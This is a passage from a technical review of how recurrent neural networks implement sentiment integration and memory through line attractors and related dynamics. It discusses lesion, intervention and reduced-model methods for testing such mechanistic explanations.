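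The gated networks' lead on Yelp suggested that they did more than count words, and the 2019 study speculated that they could somehow handle phrases such as "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) followed this up with the Yelp GRU in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*. They shuffled the words within each test review, which leaves the word counts unchanged. Accuracy fell by about 4 percent, to roughly the level of a bag-of-words model. The other gated networks lost a similar amount, but the vanilla network was insensitive to word order. Some of the loss may come from accidental phrases, since shuffling can put "not" in front of a word it did not originally negate.

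A single linearization can't account for negation, because in a linear system the final state is the sum of the words' separate effects. If "good" contributes +1, "bad" −1 and "not" some amount n, then "not good" comes to n + 1 and "not bad" to n − 1, so "not good" is more positive whatever n is. The network can get negation right only if "not" changes the effect of the word after it.

The researchers first studied how a GRU handles modifiers in an artificial language. Ordinary words had values from −2 to 2. An intensifier, "extremely", doubled the value of the next word, and a negator, "not", flipped the sign of the next four. The network had to output the running total after every word. It again developed a line attractor, but the modifiers pushed the state off the line instead of along it. The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not", matching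 the number of words each was meant to modify. While the state was off the line, the same word changed the total by a different amount.

After "extremely", they also removed the part of the state that belonged to one very fast mode, which almost completely eliminated the intensifier's effect on "bad". Removing one pair of oscillating modes did the same for "not".

To find modifiers in real reviews, the researchers measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed J_inp, which describes the network's sensitivity to its next input. The words that caused large changes included "not", "never" and "definitely", but also "two" and "poisoning". After "not" or "extremely", the Yelp GRU's state left the line and returned over 5 to 10 steps.

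They then collected the states that followed modifier words and looked for the main directions of variation perpendicular to the line. Two directions accounted for 96.2 percent of the variance. In the plane spanned by these directions, the states after negators lay in one part and the states after intensifiers in another. Displacements decayed with an average time constant of 2.6 words along one direction and 4.3 words along the other.

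These excursions lay outside the top two principal components of the network's activity, which are the ones usually plotted to show a line attractor. A direction can matter for accuracy yet account for little of the total variance if the network uses it only for a few steps at a time. A search for fixed points wouldn't have found the mechanism either, because the states that follow a modifier are not fixed points. To see what the modifiers did, the researchers had to linearize the network's response to input at those states.

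### Removing the modifier directions

If the network handles context through the modifier directions, it should lose that ability without them. To test this, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo ran the GRU and set the state's component along those directions to zero after every word. They removed three directions here instead of two.

They first tested the lesion on three short reviews: "This movie is awesome. I like it", a version with "not" and "don't", and a version with "extremely" and "definitely". The intact network produced clearly different outputs for the three. Under the lesion, the trajectories collapsed together, though the network still added up the ordinary words. Over the whole test set, according to the supplement, the lesion reduced accuracy by as much as shuffling the words did, which implies a loss of about 4 percent. Removing three random directions had a negligible effect. That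 control is weaker than it looks, because it probably removed less activity than the lesion did. In a state with around 200 dimensions or more, three random directions hold on average only about 1.5 percent of the state's squared length.

The researchers used a narrower lesion to test the beginning of reviews. The GRU's learned starting state lies far from the line, and this displacement has much the same effect as the word "extremely", so the opening words of a review count for more. They removed the two main modifier directions from the starting state only and left the rest of the run alone. Test accuracy fell by 0.17 percent (68 reviews) and training accuracy by 0.23 percent (1150 reviews). Removing a random plane from the starting state had no effect. One would expect a small loss, since the network can still use the modifier directions for every "not" that follows.

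The last words of a review also get extra weight, because the review ends before their effects can shrink. A word such as "awful" changes the logit strongly at first, and the effect then shrinks over about 50 steps to the amount that the line retains. When the researchers added 50 blank tokens to every review, test accuracy fell by 0.05 percent, or 20 reviews, and training accuracy fell by 0.2 percent, or 1000 reviews. The change on the test set is small enough to be chance, but the change on the training set suggests that the extra weight slightly improves accuracy.

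The lesions support the claim that the GRU needs the modifier directions to process context. They also partly test faithfulness under intervention, because the researchers correctly predicted that context processing would fail and integration would survive. They don't show that the network needs its line attractor. The same kind of lesion wouldn't settle that question, because the line runs in the direction of the readout, and removing that direction would ruin the output even if the network stored nothing there.

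### A better word count

The revised explanation can be written as bag-of-words with one addition: each modifier changes the weights of the words that follow it, and this change fades exponentially. The researchers based this form on their analysis of the network, where adding just three terms to the value of J_inp on the line reproduced 98 percent of its variation after modifiers. Each term was proportional to how far the state had moved along one modifier direction.

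They trained several versions of this extended word count, with 400 modifier words, and compared them with the recurrent networks.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| Plus emphasis at the beginning and end | 93.99% | 89.57% |
| Plus modifiers that rescale the ordinary word weights | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| Plus modifiers with their own word weights | 95.40% | 90.68% |
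| Plus modifiers, beginning and end, all with their own word weights | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |

On Yelp, the full version closes 91 percent of the gap between bag-of-words and the GRU. This is the best evidence for sufficiency in either study, because the additions came from an analysis of the network and each of them helped. But it is evidence about what the network computes, not how, because the extended word count is a formula with no hidden state and so has no line attractor. Its weights also came from training on reviews, not from the GRU, and it has six weights per vocabulary word, compared with one for bag-of-words.

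On IMDB, the full version beats the GRU by more than a point but falls short of the LSTM, so its score can't measure how much of the GRU's mechanism it has captured. Even on Yelp, two classifiers with 95.63 and 95.84 percent accuracy could disagree on up to 8.5 percent of reviews if they never made the same mistake. Comparing their predictions review by review would have been more informative than comparing their accuracy.

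The integration part of the explanation did extend to new tasks. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, trained networks to sort texts into more than two classes. With three classes, such as topics of news articles, the state stayed close to a flat triangle of slow points, with one corner for each class, rather than filling three dimensions as they had expected. A network that only has to pick the class with the most evidence can ignore the total amount and track the differences between classes, and N classes have N − 1 independent differences. Linearization around the slow points gave two slow modes for three classes and three for four, as this explanation requires. Simple word-count statistics of the training texts also predicted the number of dimensions. These results make it less likely that the line was a quirk of two-class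 sentiment tasks, although the evidence is again descriptive.

### A swap that neither study ran

Neither sentiment study moved the stored total from one review to another, which is what an interchange intervention would do. The experiment proposed here would fill that gap. It needs only the trained network and its list of fixed points:

1. Run the network on a source review, stop partway, and find the fixed point nearest to its state, h*_source.
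2. Run it on a base review, stop about 100 words before the end, and find the nearest fixed point there, h*_base.
3. Replace the base state h with h + h*_source − h*_base.
4. Let the network read the rest of the base review and record the final logit.

The third step replaces the base run's position along the line with the source's. It keeps the base state's displacement from the line, so a "not" the network has just read should still affect the next words.

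The high-level model has one variable for the total so far, to which it adds the contribution of the remaining words. Suppose the base review's total is +3 at the point of the swap and its remaining words add −1, for a final total of +2. The source review's total is −4 at the point of the swap and later recovers to +1. The network labels both reviews positive. After the swap, the base review's final total should be −4 − 1 = −5, and its label should be negative. Pairs like this are the most useful because a swap at a location with no effect would score zero on them.

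The output immediately after the swap would prove very little. The line runs in the direction of the readout, so moving the state along it changes the logit at once, even if the change then decays. A better test is how much of the change remains 100 words later. With a time constant of 1000 words, 90 percent should remain, compared with 37 percent for a time constant of 100. The short-lived effects that emphasise the end of a review would have almost vanished by then.

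One could therefore plot the final change in the logit against the change right after the swap, over many pairs of reviews. For the Yelp LSTM, a slope near 0.9 would support the explanation. A slope near zero would be strong evidence against it, because the network would then be restoring its original prediction from information elsewhere in the state. A slope of about 0.5 would suggest that other modes also store part of the sentiment, perhaps the two with time constants of about 100, which the 2019 study left out for simplicity. It would also count against the explanation if the swap greatly changed how much the remaining words contributed, since the amount a word adds to a running total shouldn't depend on the total so far.

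As a check, the reverse swap keeps the base run's position along the line and takes everything else from the source run. The next few words may affect the total differently, because the source's modifiers still apply, but the final output should stay close to the original. If it followed the source, the line would not be where the network stores its total. A third run, which moves the state equally far in a random direction, would show whether any large displacement changes the output.

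Similar swaps are feasible. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) reports interchange interventions on GRUs that count objects. For sentiment, the nearest precedent comes from transformers. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) replaced the value of a language model's activity along a single direction with the value from a text of the opposite sentiment. The model was Pythia-1.4b. When they used distributed alignment search to train the direction to flip the output, the swap flipped 100 percent of simple template reviews and 53.5 percent of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Swaps along a direction found only by grouping the activity into two clusters flipped 72.7 and 14.8 percent, respectively. Swaps along a random direction flipped almost none.

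Like the clustered direction, a line attractor is found without using the effect of a swap on the output, so a successful swap would be harder to attribute to an overpowered map, even if the line is curved. A failed swap would also be easier to interpret than in a transformer, where other layers and word positions can carry the same sentiment past the swap. A recurrent network of the kind in these studies passes only its hidden state forward, so if the total isn't on the line, it must be elsewhere in that state.

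## What do accurate predictions and reduced models prove?

The linearized sentiment network predicted each next state to within about 10 percent, yet it classified whole reviews much worse than the LSTM it was derived from. A model can therefore pass one prediction test and fail another. The tests differ in how much information the model receives from the original network as it runs, and in how much the test conditions differ from the data used to build the model.

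### From the next step to an intervention

In one-step prediction, the model starts from the network's true state at every step, so its errors never build up.

In free-running prediction, the model receives the starting state once and then only the inputs, so each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. What happens to an error then depends on the network's dynamics. Suppose the model makes the same small error ε at every step, in a direction with eigenvalue λ. After T steps the accumulated error is about

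ε (1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(T−1))

At the tanh unit's stable points, where λ is about 0.17, the accumulated error never exceeds 1.2ε. Along a line attractor, where λ is 1, it grows to Tε after T steps, or 175 times the one-step error by the end of an average Yelp review. At the tanh unit's unstable point, where λ is 2, it roughly doubles with every step. Free-running prediction is therefore a hard test of a claimed line attractor but an easy test of a claimed point attractor, because almost any model with a point attractor in the right place will pass.

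Held-out trials usually resemble the training trials, so a model can predict them well and still be wrong about anything that never varied. Suppose the tanh unit only ever receives pulses of +3 and −3. A model consisting of a switch that flips on any pulse of the opposite sign predicts the stored bit on every such trial, however many are run. But a pulse of +1.5 flips the switch, while the unit only moves from −0.96 to −0.39 and then returns. Testing predictions under new inputs or task conditions can catch such mistakes.

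Some wrong models pass even that test. An explanation based on the bystander tanh unit predicts the output correctly for every possible input sequence, and the mistake shows only when someone intervenes on that unit. Predicting the response to an intervention is the hardest of these tests because an intervention can put the network into states that no input produces. A model has no data on those states unless its makers also fitted it to interventions.

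### Matching the task and matching the network

A reduced model tests whether the mechanism it keeps is sufficient to reproduce the network's behaviour. This can mean solving the task, making the same mistakes, or passing through the same internal states.

Suppose a network answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. A model that answers all of them correctly agrees with the network 90 percent of the time. A model that is also 90 percent accurate, but whose errors are independent of the network's, agrees with it only 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The perfect model has the higher overall agreement even though it reproduces none of the network's errors. Agreement on just the questions the network gets wrong is more informative. The perfect model scores 0 percent on those questions, the independent one scores 10 percent, and a faithful reduced model should score close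 to 100 percent.

Errors are informative because the task doesn't determine them. Any two systems that solve a task agree wherever both are right, but they are unlikely to fail on the same questions unless they have something else in common. But a formula with no hidden state could also reproduce the errors. The most demanding comparison uses the hidden state. The reduced model runs on its own, a fixed rule translates its state into the network's, and the two should stay close throughout the trial. The extended word count for sentiment only had to match the task, not the network's hidden state.

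### Training a network together with its reduced model

Ordinary linearization accumulates errors and leaves the choice of fixed point ambiguous. To address both problems, Smith and colleagues used the Jacobian switching linear dynamical system, a reduced model trained at the same time as the network.

The switching model has its own state a(t), with as many dimensions as the hidden state. At every step, a small auxiliary network reads a(t) and chooses an expansion point e, which should be a fixed or slow point of the recurrent network. The switching model then takes one linear step around it:

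a(t+1) − e = J_rec (a(t) − e) + J_inp (x(t) − x*)

Both Jacobians are those of the recurrent network at e, so the only additional parameters are the auxiliary network's. Training minimises a sum of four terms:

w₁ L_network + w₂ L_switching + w₃ Σ ||e − F(e, x*)||² + w₄ Σ ||a − h||²

The first two terms penalise wrong answers from the network and from the switching model. The third, the quantity q from the fixed-point search, pushes the expansion points towards true fixed points. The last keeps the two sets of states close to each other. For a version of the 3-bit flip-flop task, the weights were 3, 1, 100 and 10. After training, the switching model can run without the network, and the auxiliary network supplies an expansion point for any state without a separate search.

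Smith and colleagues tested the switching model on held-out trials of 25 steps, repeating the training from 10 random starts. In one task, a 100-unit GRU performed the flip-flop. In the other, a plain 128-unit network received two noisy input streams and had to add up whichever one a context signal selected. The switching model ran for the whole trial without being reset to the true state. For comparison, they linearized an ordinarily trained network around its nearest fixed point. This approximation diverged when it ran the same way, so they reset it to the true state at every step. The switching model had a much lower error, even though its test was harder.

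The switching model also recovered a mechanism that earlier work had predicted for the integration task. In each context, a single mode with an eigenvalue of 1 added up the relevant input stream. The left eigenvector of that mode, which determines how much of an input enters it, was nearly orthogonal to the irrelevant stream. For a model of 202 neurons recorded during 2296 reaching movements by a monkey, the switching model used the same linear system at every step of every trial, which nobody had known beforehand.

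The low error comes from a network that co-training altered to fit its own explanation. The change was clear in the flip-flop task. The ordinary GRU had stable fixed points for the eight memories, with saddles between them. The co-trained GRU instead had eight marginally stable points, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1, and a looser search threshold revealed more marginal points between them. When Smith and colleagues started co-training from the trained weights of the ordinary GRU, the new solution replaced the old one, so the explanation they obtained was accurate but described a different mechanism from the ordinary GRU's.

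The held-out trials couldn't distinguish the two solutions. Each channel received a pulse on two steps out of three, on average, so the chance of five consecutive steps without a pulse was only 0.4 percent. A mode with an eigenvalue of 0.975 retains 88 percent of its value after five steps. A long stretch without pulses would probably distinguish the two solutions, since small errors shrink near a stable point and accumulate near a marginal one.

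How much the objection matters depends on the task and on what the model is for. Co-training did not dramatically change the fixed points in the integration task or in the model of the monkey's neurons, and researchers can check its effect by training the same network with and without it. Smith and colleagues describe the change as a form of regularization, and someone who wants a new network that is easy to interpret may welcome it.

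The auxiliary network could also do part of the computation itself, much as an overly expressive alignment map can, because it is nonlinear and can select a new expansion point at every step. It had little opportunity to do so in the cases tested. In the flip-flop task, the expansion points it selected fell into eight clusters, with nearly identical linearizations within each. For the monkey's neurons, it effectively selected only one linear system.

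### A slow manifold in place of a line attractor

Another way to reduce a network is to leave the network unchanged and use a nonlinear reduced model. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025) does this for a 100-unit network that makes context-dependent decisions. The network receives two sensory inputs and a context cue that indicates which input is relevant, and its output must have the same sign as that input. In 2013, Valerio Mante, David Sussillo and colleagues had explained such a network by a line attractor.

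The method starts at a fixed point and picks out its slowest or unstable eigenvectors. Farther from the fixed point, the network's trajectories curve away from these straight directions. A spectral submanifold is the smoothest surface that is tangent to the chosen eigenvectors at the fixed point and that trajectories never leave. If the surface attracts nearby states, then after a short transient we can predict the network's future from its position on the surface. An algorithm uses simulated trajectories to fit polynomials that describe the surface's shape and the motion on it.

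Under a constant sensory input, the network has two stable fixed points, one for each decision, and an unstable point between them with a single unstable direction. The submanifold is a curve through all three, and the reduced model is one equation for the position η along it:

dη/dt = a₁η + a₂η² + a₃η³ + a₄η⁴ + a₅η⁵

The mean error of the reduced trajectories was about 0.03 on a normalised scale. With the sensory input off, the states near the start of a trial lie around a stable fixed point. The reduced model of the slow curve through that point had an error of about 0.05. This tests sufficiency more strongly than the linear sentiment model did, because the curve comes from the network itself. The test applies only to constant inputs and to the period after the transient, although Marraffa and colleagues also treat noise as a small disturbance.

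The two explanations share a one-dimensional structure but disagree about how the input produces a decision. In the line-attractor account, slow points form a line with a stable fixed point for each decision, and the direction and size of the push from the input determine which one the state reaches. In the new account, the input moves the unstable point, and the state then falls towards the stable point on its own side. A simple equation with this behaviour is

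dη/dt = (η − c)(1 − η²)

The system has stable points at −1 and +1 and an unstable one at c. Suppose positive evidence sets c to −0.2 and negative evidence sets it to +0.2. A state that starts at 0 then ends at +1 if the evidence is positive and at −1 if it is negative, so the decision is right even though the system has not kept a running total of the evidence.

Marraffa and colleagues found that at an input strength of 0.036, the push along the curve points towards the wrong decision, but the network still decides correctly because its starting state lies on the correct side of the unstable point. This is evidence against inferring the decision from the direction of the push. However, the line-attractor account weighs inputs by a left eigenvector, so the comparison is fair only if the projection onto the curve weighs them the same way.

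Ordinary trials can't decide between the two accounts, because the evidence favours one side on average and both accounts predict the correct answer. The error of 0.03 doesn't decide between them either, since there is no comparable figure for a line-attractor model. Reversing the evidence halfway through a trial would help. In the equation above, a state that starts at 0 under positive evidence passes +0.2 after 0.7 time units. If the evidence turns negative after that, c moves to +0.2, but the state is already beyond it and continues to +1. An ideal integrator would instead end where it started if it received equal amounts of positive and negative evidence.

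Another possible test is to give the network a weak pulse followed by no input. An ideal line attractor would keep a trace proportional to the pulse, whereas in the reduced model the state returns to the stable fixed point. Trained line attractors also leak, so the test would have to compare the predicted rates of decay.

### One task, two mechanisms

Researchers disagreed about how to describe the decision network's single mechanism, but trained networks can also solve one task by two clearly different mechanisms. In the 2024 thesis *To attract or to oscillate*, Murray studied networks on a modular-arithmetic task inspired by the card game SET. In SET, three cards match on a feature if they are all alike or all different. If the feature's values are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the values of three matching cards add up to a multiple of 3.

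A network can keep track of such a sum by stepping across a lattice of fixed-point attractors or by shifting the phase of an oscillation, for instance by a third of a cycle for a 1 and two thirds for a 2. Murray shows that the same type of recurrent network can implement either mechanism. Since both solve the task, we can't tell from a network's accuracy which one it uses.

Murray therefore proposes looking at behaviour outside the clear cases. One test is to shift a stimulus gradually from one value to another, through the ambiguous range, and record how the answers change. The psychometric curves from this test differ between the mechanisms. That makes sense, because an attractor tends to pull an intermediate state towards one of the clear values, whereas an oscillation can keep an intermediate phase.

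The other test is to train networks on part of the data and measure how well they handle the rest, which also depends on the mechanism. Because this test requires new networks, it gives more evidence about which mechanism a given kind of training favours than about an already trained network. Ambiguous stimuli can be shown to a trained network, but the resulting curve distinguishes only between mechanisms that someone has thought of, and a third mechanism could produce the same curve as one of them.

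### Good fits to the wrong circuit

Neuroscientists often fit a recurrent model to recorded brain activity and then search the model for attractors. To find out whether this reveals the circuit's mechanism, one can try it on an artificial circuit with known wiring. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, which they presented in 2024, built two linear circuits that both add up an input:

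τ dz/dt = −z + Jz + bu

In one of them, J had a single eigenvalue of 1, which cancelled the leak −z and created a line attractor. The other was a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity passed the signal to the next. All the eigenvalues of its J were zero, and it held an input only while the signal was travelling along the chain.

Qian and colleagues recorded 5 percent of the neurons in each circuit and fitted five-dimensional linear models. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well and looked like line attractors. A common score for identifying line attractors is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the longest and second-longest time constants, with anything above 1 taken as a sign of one. Both models scored above 6, so their slowest mode lasted over 64 times as long as the next, but for the chain that mode was an artefact.

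Longer recordings wouldn't have solved the problem. For a chain driven by noise, Qian and colleagues derived the connections that a model would infer from an infinitely long recording of the first d neurons. As the chain gets longer, the model recovers the correct connections among those neurons but adds a false one, by which the last recorded neuron excites itself with a weight of 1. That neuron's input comes from unrecorded neurons, and its own past activity stands in for that input. The false connection contributes an eigenvalue of 1, which produces the line attractor.

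Under the same conditions, the method recovered a genuine line attractor in a circuit with symmetric connections, even from 5 percent of the neurons. Finding a line attractor in a partial recording is therefore weak evidence that the circuit has one, because both circuits produce that result. Failing to find one would be stronger evidence that the circuit lacks one. Researchers who study an artificial network can avoid this problem by recording every unit, but they might reintroduce it by fitting a reduced model to only a few directions of activity.

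Complete recordings can also mislead. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a simulated zebrafish larva whose visual circuit has 36 recorded units. They simulated 400 seconds of activity under four patterns of visual motion. A language model wrote and revised the code of candidate models, and a search kept those with the lowest prediction error on three of the patterns. The fourth pattern tested the models in new conditions. Each model ran freely for 256 one-millisecond steps, with the sensory input supplied.

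On held-out stretches of the three familiar patterns, the best model had just over a tenth of the error of standard forecasting methods. On the fourth pattern, its performance fell sharply. Its Jacobian showed connections in the wrong places, with units in one visual area sustaining each other's activity, whereas in the true circuit they respond only to the preceding area. After a strong perturbation, the model oscillated instead of settling at the right rate. None of these problems had shown up in free-running prediction over 256 steps.

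Lueckmann and colleagues then repeated the search with a wiring diagram that showed which connections existed but not their strengths. The best model from this search had over 30 times less error in its connections than the earlier model and over 5 times less in its response to the perturbation. It also predicted the fourth pattern much better. The diagram supplied part of the answer by ruling out the connections that the earlier model had wrongly included, but the search found the signs and relative strengths of the rest.

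They also ran the true circuit without its sensory input, and its predictions were worse than those of a baseline that assumed activity stayed at its average. A contest that withheld the input would therefore have ranked the correct mechanism below that baseline.

A model can have the right hidden states but the wrong dynamics. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) simulated the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe a nerve cell's voltage using three hidden gating variables, n, m and h. They trained models on 2080 of 2600 simulated trajectories, giving them only current and voltage. They then fitted a decoder to predict the three gates from each model's internal state and the voltage, and compared the decoded gates and their rates of change with the true equations.

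The results for the fast gate m come from 39,616 time points at which the simulated experimenter controlled the voltage. An R² of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than guessing the average.

| Internal dimensions of the model | R² for m from voltage alone | R² for m from voltage and internal state | R² for the rate of change of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.303 |
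| 6 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.109 |

Voltage alone scores 0.976, so the scores above 0.99 are less impressive than they look. The true equations scored 0.995 and 0.970 when rewritten in other coordinates, so the comparison itself didn't cause the low scores for the rate of change. Those scores are low partly because each gate relaxes towards a target with a time constant τ, so an error e in the gate adds an error of −e/τ to its rate of change. With τ at 0.1 milliseconds, an error of 0.01 in the gate produces an error of 0.1 per millisecond in the rate. The rest of the error comes from the learned dynamics, and the two errors can add up or cancel.

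For another kind of model, Zang and colleagues compared a version that received the experimenter's commands as input with one that didn't. Both decoded the gates about equally well under new protocols (R² of 0.735 and 0.740). But under controlled voltage, the version with the commands scored 0.63 for its rates of change, while the version without them scored −0.12.

These results matter for fixed-point explanations because researchers assess stability from the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, which is a matrix of derivatives. A reduced model can match the hidden state closely and still have the wrong stable directions. Where the network's equations are available, researchers should compare its Jacobians directly with the model's.

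### When prediction separates rival mechanisms

Fitted models sometimes recover the right dynamics. In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) trained a rank-2 network to remember an angle after a brief pulse. The low rank of its connection matrix confines its activity to a few dimensions. The network stored the angle with an approximate ring attractor, a closed loop of slow points. A second network, fitted to the first one's activity, had the same ring.

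Pals and colleagues also proved that, for low-rank networks with piecewise-linear units, one can find every fixed point with a manageable amount of computation. With 100 rectified units and rank 2, there are at most 5051 linear regions to check, instead of 2¹⁰⁰. The comparison between the two networks therefore didn't depend on a search that might have missed some fixed points. The conditions were favourable, however, because the second network had the same low-rank form as the first and received the same known inputs.

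*JEDI* (Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar success with a method that generates separate recurrent weights for each trial. The method reproduced the activity of a network trained on a memory task with an R² of 0.94, and its fixed points closely resembled those of the trained network.

In another experiment, Jamkhandi and colleagues drove a fixed network with sine waves of 1 to 10 Hz. They found that the eigenvalues of the fitted low-rank weights reflected the frequency, while those of full-rank models didn't, and they count this as recovering the dynamics. But the original network's recurrent weights were the same at every frequency, and the rhythm came from the input. The fitted networks had no input term, so their own weights had to generate the rhythm. The eigenvalues therefore describe the driven activity correctly, but not the original network's recurrent connections.

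A successful prediction supports an explanation only over the range tested, and it rules out only the rivals whose predictions in that range differ from the explanation's by more than the models' errors. To distinguish two mechanisms, the models must also receive the inputs that drive the network and belong to a class that can express both. Qian and colleagues' five-dimensional models couldn't represent a long feedforward chain, so their excellent fit was no evidence against one.

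A longer delay could have distinguished the chain from the line attractor without any intervention. A chain of 100 patterns, each with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, loses its signal after roughly a second. A line attractor with a time constant of a minute would retain 97 percent of its signal after two seconds.

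## How can one show that a network needs its attractor?

Silencing the bystander tanh unit reveals a mistake that prediction tests do not detect. Lesions are the most direct test of necessity, but they are hard to interpret because an attractor results from many units and connections acting together, and any of these may also have other functions.

### Three kinds of lesion

The simplest lesion silences units by setting their activity to zero. Suppose the tanh unit only has to report the sign of a pulse while the pulse lasts. A pulse of +3 moves the unit from −0.96 to 0.79, which has the right sign. Silencing the unit makes the output zero on every trial, so the task requires the unit. If we instead cut only the unit's connection to itself, its two attractors disappear, but a pulse of +3 takes it to 0.995, which still has the right sign. The task therefore requires the unit but not its attractors.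 If the network had to report the sign after a delay, cutting the self-connection would also ruin its performance.

Removing connections is more specific than silencing units, because the units can still respond to input and drive the readout. However, one connection can contribute to many fixed points, including those that appear under other inputs. In large networks, a single connection rarely sustains an attractor on its own, so researchers usually have to remove a pattern of connections.

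The third kind of lesion projects a direction out of the state. After every update, the researcher replaces h with h − (v · h)v, where v is a unit vector along that direction. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the modifier directions this way. Projecting out the direction of a line attractor erases the stored position, but it also erases any new input along the line and anything the readout would have received from that direction.

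Applying the readout to the state just before each projection solves part of this problem. Suppose an ideal integrator receives the inputs +1, +1, +1 and −1, so its output should be +2. With the ordinary projection its output is 0, but with the readout applied before the projection it is −1, the latest input. That result would show that the input and the readout still work and only the memory is lost.

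### A circuit that switches at random

A hidden Markov model jumps at random between a few hidden states, each of which produces outputs with its own probabilities. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained plain recurrent networks to produce sequences with the same statistics as those from such models, using only random noise as input. The simplest hidden Markov model had two states and switched between them with a probability of 5 percent per step. Each state produced its own preferred symbol 99 percent of the time.

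Without noise, the trained network settled to a single fixed point from random starting states. With noise, its state moved around a closed loop, slowly through two regions that corresponded to the two preferred symbols and quickly between them. This differs from the mechanism one might expect, in which each hidden state has its own point attractor and noise occasionally pushes the network from one to the other.

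Torre and colleagues traced the switching in this 150-unit network to six "kick neurons", three for each direction. The neurons in each trio excite one another and inhibit the other trio. Two larger populations, comprising about 70 neurons, accumulate noise and drive the kick neurons. When the network's state is at the edge of a slow region, the kick neurons are close to their threshold, so a little more noise can activate them and send the state to the other region.

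To test this account, Torre and colleagues multiplied the kick neurons' activity by a factor μ and, in separate runs, applied the same factor to the noise these neurons receive from the larger populations. Setting μ to 0 trapped the state in its current region in both cases, and setting it to 2 made the state overshoot the opposite region. Manipulating neurons outside the noise-accumulating populations left the switching intact. The altered and unaltered runs started from the same states and received the same noise for 60 steps. A process that switches with a probability of 5 percent per step has a 4.6 percent chance of not switching in 60 steps, so the trapping is unlikely to be due to chance.

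They also counted the critical pairs of eigenvalues, which indicate that the state rotates around the loop. These pairs disappeared when μ was 0, as one would expect if the loop had collapsed. When μ was 2, the trajectories changed but the number of pairs didn't. The count therefore indicates whether the loop exists but not how far it extends.

The lesion is unusually specific because each trio is inactive in the region from which it moves the state, so silencing it has no effect until a switch is about to begin. The experiment is good evidence that the network needs the kick circuit and the noise-driven loop to switch. But it doesn't show that the network needs its fixed point, because the lesion didn't remove the fixed point.

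### Lesions in a network with fifteen tasks

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained a 128-unit network on 15 tasks, with an input indicating which task to perform. In one task, the network had to remember the direction of a stimulus and later respond in that direction, while in another it had to respond in the opposite direction. When tasks had a step in common, the network often used the same fixed points for that step. For example, it stored an angle as a position on the same ring attractor in several tasks. Driscoll and colleagues call such a reusable structure a dynamical motif.

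They grouped the units by how much each unit's activity varied with the stimulus in each period of each task. They then silenced selected groups for whole trials, sometimes two neighbouring groups together. In six examples, the silencing impaired tasks that shared a particular step and spared tasks that didn't use it.

Driscoll and colleagues also compared the fixed points before and after each lesion. One lesion targeted units that were active when the network responded after a delay. In the two tasks described above, this lesion barely moved the fixed points while the stimulus was on, but changed them markedly during the response. In the intact network, the ring lies in directions that don't affect the readout until the network has to respond, then rotates into directions that do. After the lesion, the ring hardly rotated.

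The network may have failed to respond because an intact memory of the angle no longer reached the output. Without the comparison, one might have concluded that the memory was lost. Lesioning two groups of units that were active during the memory period tests the memory more directly. This lesion changed the fixed points and impaired performance on tasks that require storing an angle, but not on tasks that require storing a category. However, it also removes anything else those units do for the impaired tasks. Silencing them only during the memory period, instead of for the whole trial, would narrow the possible explanations.

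This method works best when motifs correspond to groups of units, as they did in networks whose units take only positive values. Networks of tanh units had similar clusters, but these didn't correspond to individual units, so projecting out directions would be a better way to isolate a motif there. The boundaries between groups also depend on an arbitrary threshold in the clustering procedure.

### Lesions of a network that tracks position

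Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, used all three kinds of lesion on a 512-unit network. The network controls an agent that earns a reward for stopping between positions 95 and 105 on a simulated track 200 units long. A cue marks this zone on half the trials, and on the rest the agent has to track its position by adding up its speed. A search for fixed points found a line attractor that preserves the position when the agent stops.

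Hawes and Nolan first clamped individual principal components of the network's activity to zero at every step. The first, second and fourth components were necessary both for good performance and for decoding the agent's position from the activity. Clamping the sixth component, which accounts for 4.1 percent of the variance, cut performance on uncued trials by 93 percent but barely affected decoding. Because the network still represented the agent's position, this drop in performance provides little evidence about the position memory.

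They also clamped the first two components at values from particular places on the track. The agent never stopped when the values came from far outside the reward zone, and it stopped everywhere when they came from just before or inside the zone. This is strong evidence that the two components control stopping. But the researchers supplied the values at every step, so the network didn't have to maintain them itself, and the experiment couldn't test whether it needs a line attractor to do so.

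To find influential neurons, Hawes and Nolan silenced each neuron's recurrent output in turn, left its connection to the output layers intact, and measured how far the agent's most likely stopping point moved. Manipulating the neurons with the largest effects, fewer than 2 percent of the network, shifted the stopping point predictably. When they instead chose neurons by their contribution to the leading components, they needed larger groups to do this. The comparison somewhat favours the first group, whose neurons were chosen for their effect on stopping. Still, it suggests that a neuron's importance can't be safely inferred from its share of the activity that shows the attractor.

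For the last kind of lesion, they decomposed the recurrent weights into 512 patterns of connections, called modes, and ordered them by strength. The first two modes mainly encode position. At half the usual speeds, removing the self-connection of either mode reduced the reward on uncued trials to zero. Doing the same to any mode from the fourth to the tenth had no effect.

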